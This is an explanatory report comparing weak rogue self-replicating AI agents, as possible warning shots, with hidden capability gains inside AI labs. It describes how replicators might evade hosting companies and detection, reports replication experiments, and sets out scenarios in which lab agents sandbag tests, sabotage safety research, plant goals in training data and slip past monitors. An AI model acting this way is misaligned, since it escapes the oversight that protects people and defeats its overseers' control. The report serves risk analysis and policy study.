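# Weak rogue AI agents as warning shots, and unseen capability gains inside AI labs

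## What is being compared, and what exactly is the claim?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. People who study the risks of such agents worry about, among other things, two ways humans could lose control of them. Agents might copy themselves from one computer to the next with nobody in charge. Or they might do the research that produces their successors, inside the companies that build them, and make those successors far more capable than anyone outside realises. Some researchers argue that the first would at least give society a useful warning if the agents were weak, while the second might give outsiders no comparable sign.

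Two invented scenes show the contrast. In the first, three thousand copies of an agent are running on rented servers in a dozen countries, and nobody controls them. Each copy pays for its server partly with stolen card numbers and partly by doing odd jobs, such as fixing websites and writing product descriptions for clients who think it is a person. If a server for one copy rents for a dollar an hour, together the copies need $72,000 a day. Hosting companies close accounts over bad payments, and the copies open new ones. These agents could not bring down a government or a bank, and they fall further behind the best AI systems every month. But they leave a trail of unpaid bills, cheated cardholders and puzzled clients.

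In the second scene, a leading AI company, or lab, uses several thousand agents to develop its next model. The agents write the training code, run experiments around the clock and find a much more efficient way to train. The resulting model is far stronger than anything on sale. The lab keeps it in-house, uses it to help develop the following model, and announces nothing. Nobody outside has lost any money, and the lab's public products work as they did the month before.

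### What the agents can do

The agents in the first scene can replicate autonomously, meaning they can obtain computing power and run more copies of themselves without human help. The steps are ordinary. An agent opens an account with a cloud provider, pays for a virtual machine, installs its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and starts the copy. It may be easier to leave the weights where they are. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another is in text files of instructions and memory, so an agent could copy those files to a new server and buy access to the underlying model from the company that sells it. Such a copy runs only as long as the company keeps serving the model.

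Replication alone does not make an agent hard to stop. If an agent spreads by the same routine every time, all hosting companies can block it once one of them recognises the routine. Such an agent lacks adaptation, which means changing its methods or its own setup to survive obstacles such as shutdown attempts. An agent can also adapt without copying itself. For example, it might stay on the machine it started on but retrain itself slightly, so that its files no longer match the fingerprint that a security scanner looks for.

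An agent can acquire resources without copying itself, for example by using some of its host system's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. According to Fortune (2026), a Chinese agent reportedly did such mining, for reasons that remained unclear. Copying can also happen without any loss of control. A company might tell its agents to rent more servers and start more instances as business grows, and its managers could stop them at any time.

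A weak rogue replicator is a self-copying agent under no one's control that cannot by itself overpower institutions or match the leading labs' progress. The definition leaves open how hard such an agent would be to remove. Some writers think agents able both to replicate and to adapt well would be impossible to eradicate, and that competition among the copies would make them more capable over time. If so, an agent that fits this definition at first might not fit it later.

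The second scene involves different abilities. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It becomes self-improvement when a system's work makes that system or its successor more capable. Neither requires rogue behaviour. For example, agents could test a thousand training recipes overnight, give engineers the best one for the next model, and shut down on schedule without resistance. Internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, is broader. It includes using an unreleased model only to draft the company's contracts, and using a model that is also available to the public.

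The two scenes can overlap. An agent could copy itself without authorisation on its developer's own machines, and most of the 2026 AI incidents relevant to the comparison involved agents running on developers' infrastructure.

### What counts as a warning shot

Writers on AI often use "warning shot" for an event that hurts a great many people, although in ordinary speech a warning shot hurts nobody. They have never quite agreed on what the phrase covers.

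AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety, traces the term's first use in the field to *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano imagined an economy full of AI systems that occasionally fail in alarming ways, such as an automated corporation running off with the money. Because the overall risk would be hard to pin down and the remedies expensive, he thought society might not manage a response "until we have a clear warning shot". He also thought that getting good at catching small failures early could, perversely, prevent the medium-sized ones that might have alarmed everybody.

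A year later the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where much writing on AI risk appears, "What are the most plausible 'AI Safety warning shot' scenarios?" He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, in governments and AI research for example, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something about as final. When asked to be more precise, he said that more than half of those who were then sceptical or dismissive would have to change their minds. His example was an AI system about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but takes over only North Korea. He thought such events unlikely because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people yet too weak to succeed, and a system in that narrow range would probably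 recognise that it was too weak and wait.

One respondent called this bar too high, because by the same standard COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for worse pandemics, and perhaps no existential risk would ever have a warning shot again. The respondent expected many lesser incidents, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users, and thought these would convince most people that there was a serious problem. Another respondent suggested that an AI system with a poor grasp of its own physical situation might do a lot of damage and then wreck the data centre it was running on.

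Much of the disagreement is about how serious an incident must be to persuade sceptics. If only an attempted conquest would persuade them, the range of capability that produces warning shots is narrow, as Kokotajlo thought, but if embezzlement is enough, the range is wide and easily includes weak rogue replicators that commit petty crimes. Participants in the discussion also considered events that would persuade a tenth of the sceptics, and series of minor incidents that would together persuade most of them. Such a series also better describes what three thousand scattered agents would cause.

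Other definitions depend on how much harm the event causes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. For milder cases, it uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern about an existential risk, and "fire alarm" for a warning sign that creates common knowledge of the danger, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows. AISafety.info records a broad usage that covers any worrying event caused by AI and a narrow one that requires a disaster such as mass death. An AI system's failed attempt to break out of its safeguards would count only in the broad sense.

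Even well-known accidents count as warning shots under some definitions but not others. AISafety.info lists the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 as a notable warning shot. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies precedents for AI, rates the harm from that accident as too small to measure, so the accident fails the EA Forum's test. AI Impacts also notes that writers use this family of terms inconsistently, and they still do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, describes a warning shot as a limited disaster that serves as a "Chernobyl moment". *Warning shots*, a post from 2026, also uses the term for a deadly accident, but includes "less harmful warning shots like the Hugging Face Incident", in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models.

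The claim also depends on whose minds have to change. One demanding standard is that more than half of policymakers should want to stop AI development. This is much stricter than requiring an event to make the risk salient, since a legislator can be alarmed and still prefer a reporting rule or a research budget. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open the question of which warning shots would influence which decision makers. For example, researchers might respond to a test failure that newspapers wouldn't report.

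Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular. In a comment that a reader reposted under Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People promise to believe in a risk once an event convinces them of it, but the same event can look like a warning to one person and an easily fixed bug to another. Elmore similarly thinks a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have a picture of the world in which it means something. This is a good objection to any definition that requires the event to persuade people. It is much weaker if one first describes the event in terms a sceptic could check, then asks separately whom it persuaded and what they did.

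The broad sense of "warning shot" suits the comparison best. In this sense, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows many people that a much larger danger is real. It may do serious damage, or it may be a near miss that could have caused serious harm but did not.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that weak replicators would warn society, and that gains inside a lab would not, breaks down as follows.

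1. Weak rogue replicators would cause incidents.
2. People would notice those incidents and trace them to AI.
3. Capability gains inside a lab would give outsiders no comparable sign.
4. The incidents would persuade people of the larger danger.
5. That persuasion would change policy in time.

Premise 1 needs more than the existence of such agents. Copies that earned their rent honestly, or lay dormant on forgotten machines, might cause no incident for a long while. The later question that tests this is *Would a scattered population of weak agents be noticed?*

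The same question bears on premise 2, which also requires attribution, meaning evidence that an AI system acting without instruction caused an event, and whose system it was. Elmore imagines an AI system that causes the deaths of intensive-care patients in several hospitals. One hospital suspects a power cut, another a faulty firmware update, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. People who know about an incident can also delay telling the public. The disclosure lag is the time between an incident and the public learning of it. *What did the incidents of 2026 show about who notices, and when?* examines both attribution and delay in real cases.

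Premise 3 is the only one about labs, and it depends heavily on the word "comparable". It allows for rumours, leaks and published test scores, as long as none of these is as hard to overlook as a wave of fraud. *What can outsiders learn about capability gains inside a lab?* tests whether that is true.

Premise 4 involves a leap from incidents in which weak agents steal and spread to the larger danger of a much stronger system, possibly one that neither leaves the lab nor misbehaves in public until it is too late to stop. The respondent who expected embezzling AI employees also thought that these failures might disappear one by one until the only kind left was patient treachery. Whether the earlier failures served as a warning would then depend, the respondent said, "entirely on how much people are willing to generalize". *Would trouble from weak agents persuade people of the larger danger?*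 discusses that leap.

Premise 5 depends on a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics make a major change possible. "In time" means while a response can still prevent the catastrophe. The report tests this premise against history (*When have disasters and near misses changed policy?*) and recent events (*How much did the incidents of 2026 change policy?*).

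*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another post from 2026, sets out a similar checklist. For a warning shot to lead to effective action, it must be likely to occur, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected; people must attribute it to AI; it must turn them against further AI development; and a suitable policy must be ready. Likelihood corresponds to premise 1 and attribution to premise 2. Being visceral, sudden and unexpected helps a warning shot get noticed as well as persuade people. Turning people against AI development falls between premises 4 and 5, because people could accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that their own side needs more of it. Nothing in the list matches premise 3, since the post does not compare warning shots with quiet progress in a lab. It grades pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks but leaves fully autonomous rogue AI for later work, so it does not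 assess weak replicators.

Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 form a chain, which can be less plausible than it feels even when each step is plausible. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. Premise 3 is separate. If it is false, weak replicators might still give a useful warning, but a lab's own progress might too, and the contrast between them shrinks or disappears.

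None of the five premises is about which of the two dangers is greater. The contrast is worrying only if the development that gives less warning is at least as dangerous as the other, and that needs a separate argument.

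## Why might gains inside a lab be the greater danger?

In 2024, AI safety researchers argued about how much to fear agents that replicate and adapt. Some thought such agents could push the world past a point of no return, while others thought they would be much less important than what happened inside the labs. The second view is more convincing if the agents stay weak, but whether they would is a large part of the dispute.

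### The case for fearing replicators most

If a model could replicate, adapt and earn enough to cover its costs, and its weights leaked or its developer published them, volunteers would soon share the file over peer-to-peer networks. No authority could recall it. Eradication would have to be complete, because one surviving copy could restart the spread. Even if cloud companies wiped every machine they own, somebody could download the model and run it again, or a dormant copy on a home computer could become active. Switching off the internet would do more harm than the agents, because the logistics that feed cities depend on it.

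The population would grow exponentially as long as each copy earned more than its rent. Growth would probably level off, but this did little to reassure the people most worried about replicators. A stable population would be like an endemic virus, which people live with because they cannot get rid of it.

Selection would then act on the copies. Those that resist shutdown or find money leave more descendants, so the population comes to consist of agents with those traits, whatever the original agent was for. The same pressure acts on goals. If the original agent was set up to run an online shop, copies that use the shop's takings to buy servers will outlast copies that spend them on refunds for unhappy customers. Over a long enough time, on this view, selection favours agents that take resources from people. One proponent put the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60 percent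 if agents with full powers of adaptation got loose.

In this argument, the point of no return is when removing the agents becomes impossible or requires more sacrifice than any government will accept. It comes well before any catastrophe, and nothing dramatic has to happen then. The first replicators might be clumsy and easy to stop. Later ones might be popular because they fix websites cheaply, and similar agents would be speeding up research and making money for their owners. Society could pass the point of no return while most people still thought AI was going well. If serious trouble starts only after removal has become impossible, the warning from weak replicators comes too late for that danger, though it might still be in time for a different one inside the labs.

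The argument is weakest on speed. Variation and selection produce improvements more slowly than engineers who design them. Proponents conceded this to sceptics, but answered that open-source programmers would do much of the improving by shrinking models and finding ways to run them across many small machines. That is plausible, but the outcome would then depend on human developers, whom governments can regulate.

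### Life on the fringes

Sceptics replied that escaped agents would have to live at the fringes of society, evading hosting companies and police every day. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading labs with far less computing power. Growth would not solve the problem, because a network that spends millions of dollars on servers looks like a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways of finding. This argument was about agents of roughly human ability, or slightly above. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, could overcome all of these obstacles.

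Meanwhile, companies would be deploying millions of other models on purpose. Some of these might be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, but nobody would be hunting them. They would have accounts, budgets and sensitive jobs, including AI research, so a misaligned model in a lab would start with most of what an escaped agent struggles to get.

The sceptics also thought that people had misunderstood why researchers test whether models can replicate. Researchers chose replication as a benchmark because it is concrete and easier to measure than other dangerous abilities, and because a model that cannot do it is probably not capable of anything much worse. But a decent software engineer can rent a server and install a model on it, while subverting an important institution probably takes at least expert hacking. If so, agents may be able to replicate well before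 they can do great harm, and weak rogue replicators would exist in the meantime.

There are two good objections to the idea that rogue agents would be hunted and kept on the fringes. First, people might not hunt them. Participants in the debate knew of no law that forbids an autonomous AI from existing, and a crackdown would need the cooperation of dozens of countries. If the agents behaved like small companies and did no visible harm, governments might leave them alone. Second, a hunt might fail. Hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security habits, could hold out as insurgent groups and hacker networks do. Suitable chips are scattered around the world, and one participant reported renting 24 high-end ones the week before without any identity check. Even so, the researcher who pressed this objection did not expect rogue agents to get as many chips as a well-funded lab, so they could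 be very hard to eradicate and still be weak.

The two sides disagreed most usefully about what would happen if governments paused AI development. One side argued that replicators might keep improving through the pause and eventually overtake the labs. Sceptics answered that a world able to pause the labs could easily restrain replicators too. They compared the agents to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to invent something worse than nuclear weapons. If there were enough political will to stop that race, they argued, North Korea's programme would be easy to stop as well. This seems too quick, because a scattered population of agents lacks the address, employees and power bill that a lab has. One participant guessed that fairly powerful rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work, which would matter even if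 the labs were the main danger.

### Competition for the rent money

Replicators that earn money by working also need customers, and human-run businesses would compete for those customers. Companies whose agents multiply under human control would probably exist first, since that is easier than full autonomy. They would keep entering the market as long as AI work earned more than its computing power cost. For example, a replicator might earn $1.30 an hour using a chip it rents for $1. A company with a bulk discount could rent the same chip for 80 cents and charge 95 cents for the same work. The replicator would lose money if it matched that price.

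In mid-2026, competition had not cut margins nearly that far at the top of the market. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But those customers were paying for some of the best models available. Agents running on older or smaller models would sell at the cheap end of the market, where anyone with the same open model and a cheaper chip could undercut them.

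The economic argument does not apply to theft. An agent on hijacked machines pays no rent for them, and honest companies do not compete for the proceeds of fraud. Competition would therefore remove the replicators that tried to earn money legally and leave the criminal ones, which would harm their victims but probably be easier to notice.

### What $87.6 million a year buys

If an hour on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, cost $1, then 10,000 agents running continuously on one GPU each would spend $10,000 an hour, or $87.6 million a year.

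Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That is about $17.9 billion a year, roughly 200 times what the agents spend. Some of the money went to serving customers, but Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year total went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That part comes to about $11.9 billion a year, or 135 times the agents' spending, and it would take about 1.35 million such agents to match it.

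This makes it very unlikely that replicators that fund themselves could keep up with a lab by training models as the lab does. They are probably even further behind than the ratio suggests. One participant in the 2024 debate guessed that the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) might take up 5 terabytes. A model of that size would fill at least 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 10,000 chips would run fewer than 160 copies. A chip earning money to cover its rent can't be used for research at the same time. Chips scattered across many hosting accounts also lack the fast connections that labs use to train large models.

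The ratio is a much worse guide to harm. Ten thousand competent hackers could do a lot of damage with $87.6 million, and an agent that steals computing power may control far more than it pays for. Anthropic's budget is not evidence that its models are misaligned, or that doubling the budget would double the pace of progress. The figure of 135 is also rough, because the $1 price is invented and the company pays for more than chip rental.

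### How harm could start inside a lab

A misaligned system in a lab would be able to reach some of that computing power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, describes two ways this could end badly. Apollo studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

In the first scenario, a lab assigns AI research to a system without knowing that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The system needs chips for experiments, access to the lab's code and probably permission to change it. Unless the lab sets limits, the system may also be able to alter the tools used to oversee it, or the weights and training of its successors.

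The system could earn more autonomy by doing good research nearly all the time. Occasionally, though, it might underperform on a test for dangerous abilities to avoid tighter restrictions, sabotage safety research that could lead to better-aligned models, or build up computing power for its own use. It could also shape the next model directly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents that generate training data could embed dangerous goals in it. The next model would be more capable, would take over a larger share of the research, and could pass the same goals to the model after that. By the time anyone noticed, people might no longer be able to control the system.

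Stix and colleagues observe that for about a decade, outsiders could watch AI capabilities improve and extrapolate fairly well. If a lab's agents sharply accelerated its research, its AI capabilities could rise above that trend without anyone outside knowing, and governments would then be preparing for systems much weaker than the ones that existed.

The second scenario could happen even if the AI system is aligned. A lab might let only a handful of people use its best model, or in the extreme case only its chief executive. If the model can do the work of a vast research staff, those people could gain economic and political power without any rival, regulator or legislature knowing. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly. Less senior staff might also abuse their access. An employee who can rewrite a model's standing instructions could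 tell it to always act in that employee's interest, and one who can tamper with training could try to instil a loyalty that persists across generations of models.

Stix and colleagues say their account of how labs treat internal systems is speculative, and that there was no public evidence of what permissions those systems had. The scheming researchers had seen by then was incompetent and took place in controlled tests. There is better evidence that labs want to hand their research to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as making AI self-improvement the core of its business plan. On his reading, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to give its research agents broad permissions, and reason to be impatient with checks that slow them down.

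### What could overturn the ranking

The ranking depends first on replicators staying weak. Even if they always remain two years behind the labs, in two years they will be able to do what the best systems do today. Whether that makes them more dangerous depends on how quickly everyone else's defences improve. One sceptic forecast in 2026 that rogue agents would never hold more than 1 percent of the computing power used to run AI models, because defenders would have better models and far more chips. The sceptic allowed for exceptions, such as labs neglecting their own security or governments preventing labs from deploying their best models to defend the internet.

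Defenders also have to use the help they are offered. In reply to that forecast, someone who works in cyber security estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a medium-skilled group for more than a few weeks. They based the estimate on their clients, who had often just been hacked, and tried to correct for that bias. Even if the true share is much lower, replicators would have plenty of easy targets for years.

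Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow have already built a prototype virus that doesn't need to rent computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in his newsletter *Import AI*. The virus uses AI models to break into computers, then runs those models on its victims' GPUs to work out how to infect more. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. This considerably weakens the economic argument. It does less to weaken the argument about keeping pace with the labs, because the prototype used small models and did not improve itself as it spread.

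Self-improvement with few resources would be much more worrying. Clymer and colleagues consider agents that, with little computing power or human help, could within about a year become able to disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. If such an agent escaped while still weak, it might become extremely dangerous after months or years of improving itself, so the 135-to-1 ratio would offer little reassurance. They treat this as speculation and say that AI may never reach that threshold.

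Each danger can also make the other worse. A replicator doesn't need to do its own research if it can steal a lab's weights or if developers publish strong enough models, so faster progress inside a lab makes whatever might later escape more capable. Clymer and colleagues also describe a case that combines the two dangers, in which agents inside a lab take chips meant for experiments and use them to copy themselves to new machines or to find ways past their monitors. Those agents would be rogue replicators using a lab's computing power without paying for it. Rogue agents loose on the internet would, in turn, give labs a good excuse to keep building stronger models for defence. On balance, this supports ranking the danger inside labs first, since labs are a likely source of the most dangerous replicators. Securing their weights and chips is worthwhile whichever danger is greater.

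Finally, lab systems might turn out to be well aligned. That would remove the scheming scenario but not the risk of a small group seizing power, because such a group would want an obedient system. Misalignment also doesn't have to be likely for the lab to be the greater danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that weak replicators were certain to cause $1 billion in losses and a disaster that began inside a lab would cost $10 trillion. The lab would be the greater danger in expectation if the chance of that disaster were above 1 in 10,000. No sum of money can represent human extinction, and the same arithmetic would apply to replicators. If they had a similar chance of growing into a catastrophe, $1 billion would be far too low an estimate of their expected losses.

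## Would a scattered population of weak agents be noticed?

An agent on a rented or stolen computer depends on other people to supply the machine, handle the payments and, unless it carries its own model, sell it access to one. If there were thousands of these agents, some of those people would very probably notice something wrong. They would be much less likely to work out that the cause was an AI system with nobody in charge, and unless they did, the trouble would not serve as a warning about AI.

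### The traces that survival leaves

There is no known population of such agents to study, so this list is an informed guess about what they would leave behind.

| Trace | Who would see it first | What they would probably take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Charges on a stolen card | The cardholder, then the bank | Ordinary card fraud |
| An unpaid server bill | The hosting company's billing staff | A customer who has vanished, or someone abusing free trials |
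| A hijacked cloud account | The account's owner, when a large bill arrives | A criminal mining cryptocurrency |
| Complaints about spam, scams or attempted break-ins | The targets, then the hosting company's abuse desk | A human spammer, or an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked machines) |
| Very large file transfers and unusually busy GPUs | Whoever runs the network | Data theft, or normal AI work |
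| A steady stream of requests to a commercial model | The company that sells the model | A customer's automated software |
| Many small payments through new accounts or cryptocurrency wallets | A payment service or exchange | Money laundering, or a small business |

Every row has a familiar explanation in which a person is responsible, and today that explanation is nearly always right. A bank that refunds a $40 charge has little reason to find out who made it, or whether it was a person at all. The evidence would also be split between companies, since the bank would have the card number, the hosting company would have the server, and neither would normally see the other's records.

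The company that sells the model is best placed to recognise an uncontrolled agent, because it can read the agent's instructions and much of its reasoning. But its investigators are used to looking for people. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) labels those who abuse the company's models "Generative Threat Groups", which include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money and people with political motives. If an owner lost control of an agent, investigators might label it as another of these groups. Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that a later search of the company's test logs found an incident that the first search had missed.

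### Copying a model or copying a text file

How visible the agents are depends partly on what they copy. An agent that carries its own model has to copy the weights to each new machine. In tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, the weights of the largest model that copied itself were about 119 gigabytes. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cyber security, thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would expose such agents, according to remarks he made to the Guardian, relayed in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

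The Palisade researchers Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) are less sure. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they agree that copying produces signals, such as large transfers and unusual GPU activity. But large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and the copies in their tests varied in how they moved the files and set themselves up, so there was no single pattern to look for. Both sides may be right. A 100-gigabyte transfer would stand out at an accountancy firm, but such a firm rarely owns the GPUs to run the model. The agent needs machines that already do AI work, where the transfer looks least odd.

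The agents also replicate much faster than companies typically detect intruders. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days. A company might well find its copy, but long after that copy had produced others.

An agent can avoid the large transfer of model weights by copying only its text files. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into a long-running assistant. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, while the weights in Palisade's test were about 2.4 million times larger. On a free hosting plan there may be no bill, and the server looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model.

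These personality replicators are harder for a hosting company to spot but easier for a model seller, which handles all their requests. *Personality self-replicators* suggests that hosting companies watch for servers that call models frequently, that model sellers learn to recognise such agents' requests, and that payment services demand better proof of identity when they suspect a customer is such an agent. An agent could respond by disguising its requests or changing suppliers, and it might keep its character after a change. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, researchers had a persona running on a specially trained version of GPT-4o direct its own transfer to the ordinary version, and then to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from another company. The persona struggled to tell the first copy from itself. However, people set all this up, and the persona did not have to pay for a server.

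Dependence on good models is probably still a serious weakness. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a working program that copies itself, with copies that can do the same. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers also compressed eighteen models and ran them on their own machines, and none of these succeeded. Writing such a program is only one of the skills a replicator needs, but the models easiest to hide on somebody's laptop were the worst at it.

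### From noticing to recognising

An invented example illustrates how much detection and attribution can differ. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, replaced as they disappear, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per week of being noticed doing something suspicious. If detections are independent, the chance that people notice at least one of *n* agents in a given week is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each agent's weekly chance of being noticed. Here that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. On average, people notice one agent a week.

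If investigators recognise only 1 in 100 of those cases as an uncontrolled AI system, each agent's weekly chance of being recognised falls to 0.001 percent, and the chance that at least one of the thousand is recognised falls to about 1 percent a week. Over a year, that chance is 1 − 0.99^52, or 41 percent. People would have noticed about 52 agents by then, but there would still be a 59 percent chance that nobody had recognised any of them as an uncontrolled AI system.

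Increasing the number of agents from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the chance of recognition within a year to about 99 percent. The chance rises just as much if the number stays at 1,000 but investigators recognise 1 case in 10. Teaching abuse desks to recognise ownerless agents could therefore improve the chance of a warning as much as a tenfold increase in the number of agents, and would be far safer.

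Real copies would share a design and probably its flaws, so their chances of being detected would not be independent. Suppose hosting companies have a 0.1 percent chance each week of finding a pattern that exposes all 1,000 agents at once. The average number of detections is the same as before, but the chance of any detection within a year is only 5 percent, so similar copies would go unnoticed for longer. Once exposed, a thousand related accounts would be far more likely than one unpaid bill to attract an expert, and much harder to misunderstand.

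Investigators' judgements would not be independent either. The first correct identification would help a great deal, since other companies could search their records for the same signs. But if the first analyst wrongly blames a cryptocurrency-mining gang, and colleagues attribute every similar case to it, later sightings would not make recognition more likely. In the extreme case, where the first judgement determines all the others, the chance of recognition stays at 1 percent however many agents are found.

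### Would only the quiet ones survive?

The calculation also assumes that agents stay equally easy to notice. That could change, because hosting companies and police would remove the most noticeable agents first. More effective removal might therefore leave a population that is harder to notice.

The effect could be large. For example, a population might start with 900 careless agents, of which people catch 10 percent a week, and 100 careful ones, of which they catch 1 percent. If both kinds copy themselves at the same rate and the total stays at 1,000, careful agents make up about 94 percent of the population after a year, and weekly detections fall from 91 to about 15. A team handling abuse reports might reasonably take this drop as a sign that there were fewer agents, although there would still be 1,000.

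This example gives the careful agents a big advantage, however, because it assumes that caution has no drawbacks. An agent that sends fewer scam messages, avoids large transfers and waits weeks between copies also earns less and spreads more slowly. Suppose that out of every 100 careless agents, people remove 10 a week, but the rest earn enough to start 15 new ones. Out of every 100 careful agents, people remove only 1 a week, but the rest earn enough to start only 2. The careless agents then grow by 5 percent a week and the careful ones by 1 percent, so selection favours the careless agents.

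Tests that Anthropic published in October 2026 show that hiding on inconspicuous devices can make an AI very slow. Its researchers spread a model with 26 billion parameters across fifteen cheap Android TV boxes, where few people would look for an AI system. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. At that speed, a page of about 400 tokens takes 17 minutes. Anthropic thought such a replicator would be hard to shut down but might need days to double its numbers, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. It would also still send traffic through an internet provider. When providers that knew what to look for quarantined customers infected by Mirai, a botnet of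 household devices, 92 percent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 percent where customers got no notice, La Nouvelle Tribune reports.

Weak agents would also be clumsy at hiding, since it takes some skill to know which behaviour alarms a fraud department. They could improve by trial and error, which would be fairly easy for personality replicators because an agent can edit its own text files. Changing a model's weights is harder. Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that to change its behaviour the way some worms do, an AI botnet would have to retrain its models. He added that Anthropic had not attempted this.

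The first waves would probably be the easiest to see, because selection for agents that hide well takes time and the first agents would have had no practice. Dismissing the first year's cases as ordinary crime would therefore do more harm than making the same mistake later, since investigators may have fewer and subtler cases to learn from in the second year.

### What replication experiments have shown

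Researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, and the later results are harder to dismiss than the first. These results bear on how soon there might be rogue agents to notice and how clumsy those agents would be.

In an early experiment that the press covered widely at the start of 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open models software for operating a computer and told them to replicate. Over ten trials each, Meta's model produced a separate working copy of itself 50 percent of the time and Alibaba's 90 percent, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. Air and colleagues recount a second Fudan study in which a smaller Alibaba model succeeded 70 percent of the time. The models already had access to the computers they copied themselves to, so these experiments tested whether they could install a copy much more than whether the copy could survive.

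*RepliBench*, a set of 20 tests from 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether AI models can get hold of model weights, obtain money or computing power, install a copy, and keep it running. The tests used simulated services where possible. On 15 of the 20 tests, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Every model failed an identity check of the kind a bank might require.

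AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model's success rate on 11 of those tests rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. Agents with those abilities would be easy to notice in the real world, because they would leave many new accounts and failed installations. AISI thought models were unlikely at the time to succeed outside the laboratory, and warned that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality or would try to.

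In May 2026, Palisade tested the steps together. It built deliberately vulnerable servers and told each agent to break into one, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request. Leaving out runs in which the agent refused, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that runs on a single GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, against 2 of 36 for Opus 4, which came out nine months earlier. The Claude models copied an open model's weights because they had no access to their own. Some of the other results are lower when refusals are counted. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, but in 7 percent of all runs.

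In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine and left it alone. It copied itself to three more machines in a chain that crossed three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade also built a simulator that used Opus's test results to project 13,000 copies within twelve hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers stressed that this was an upper limit. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of machines as easy to enter as those in the tests.

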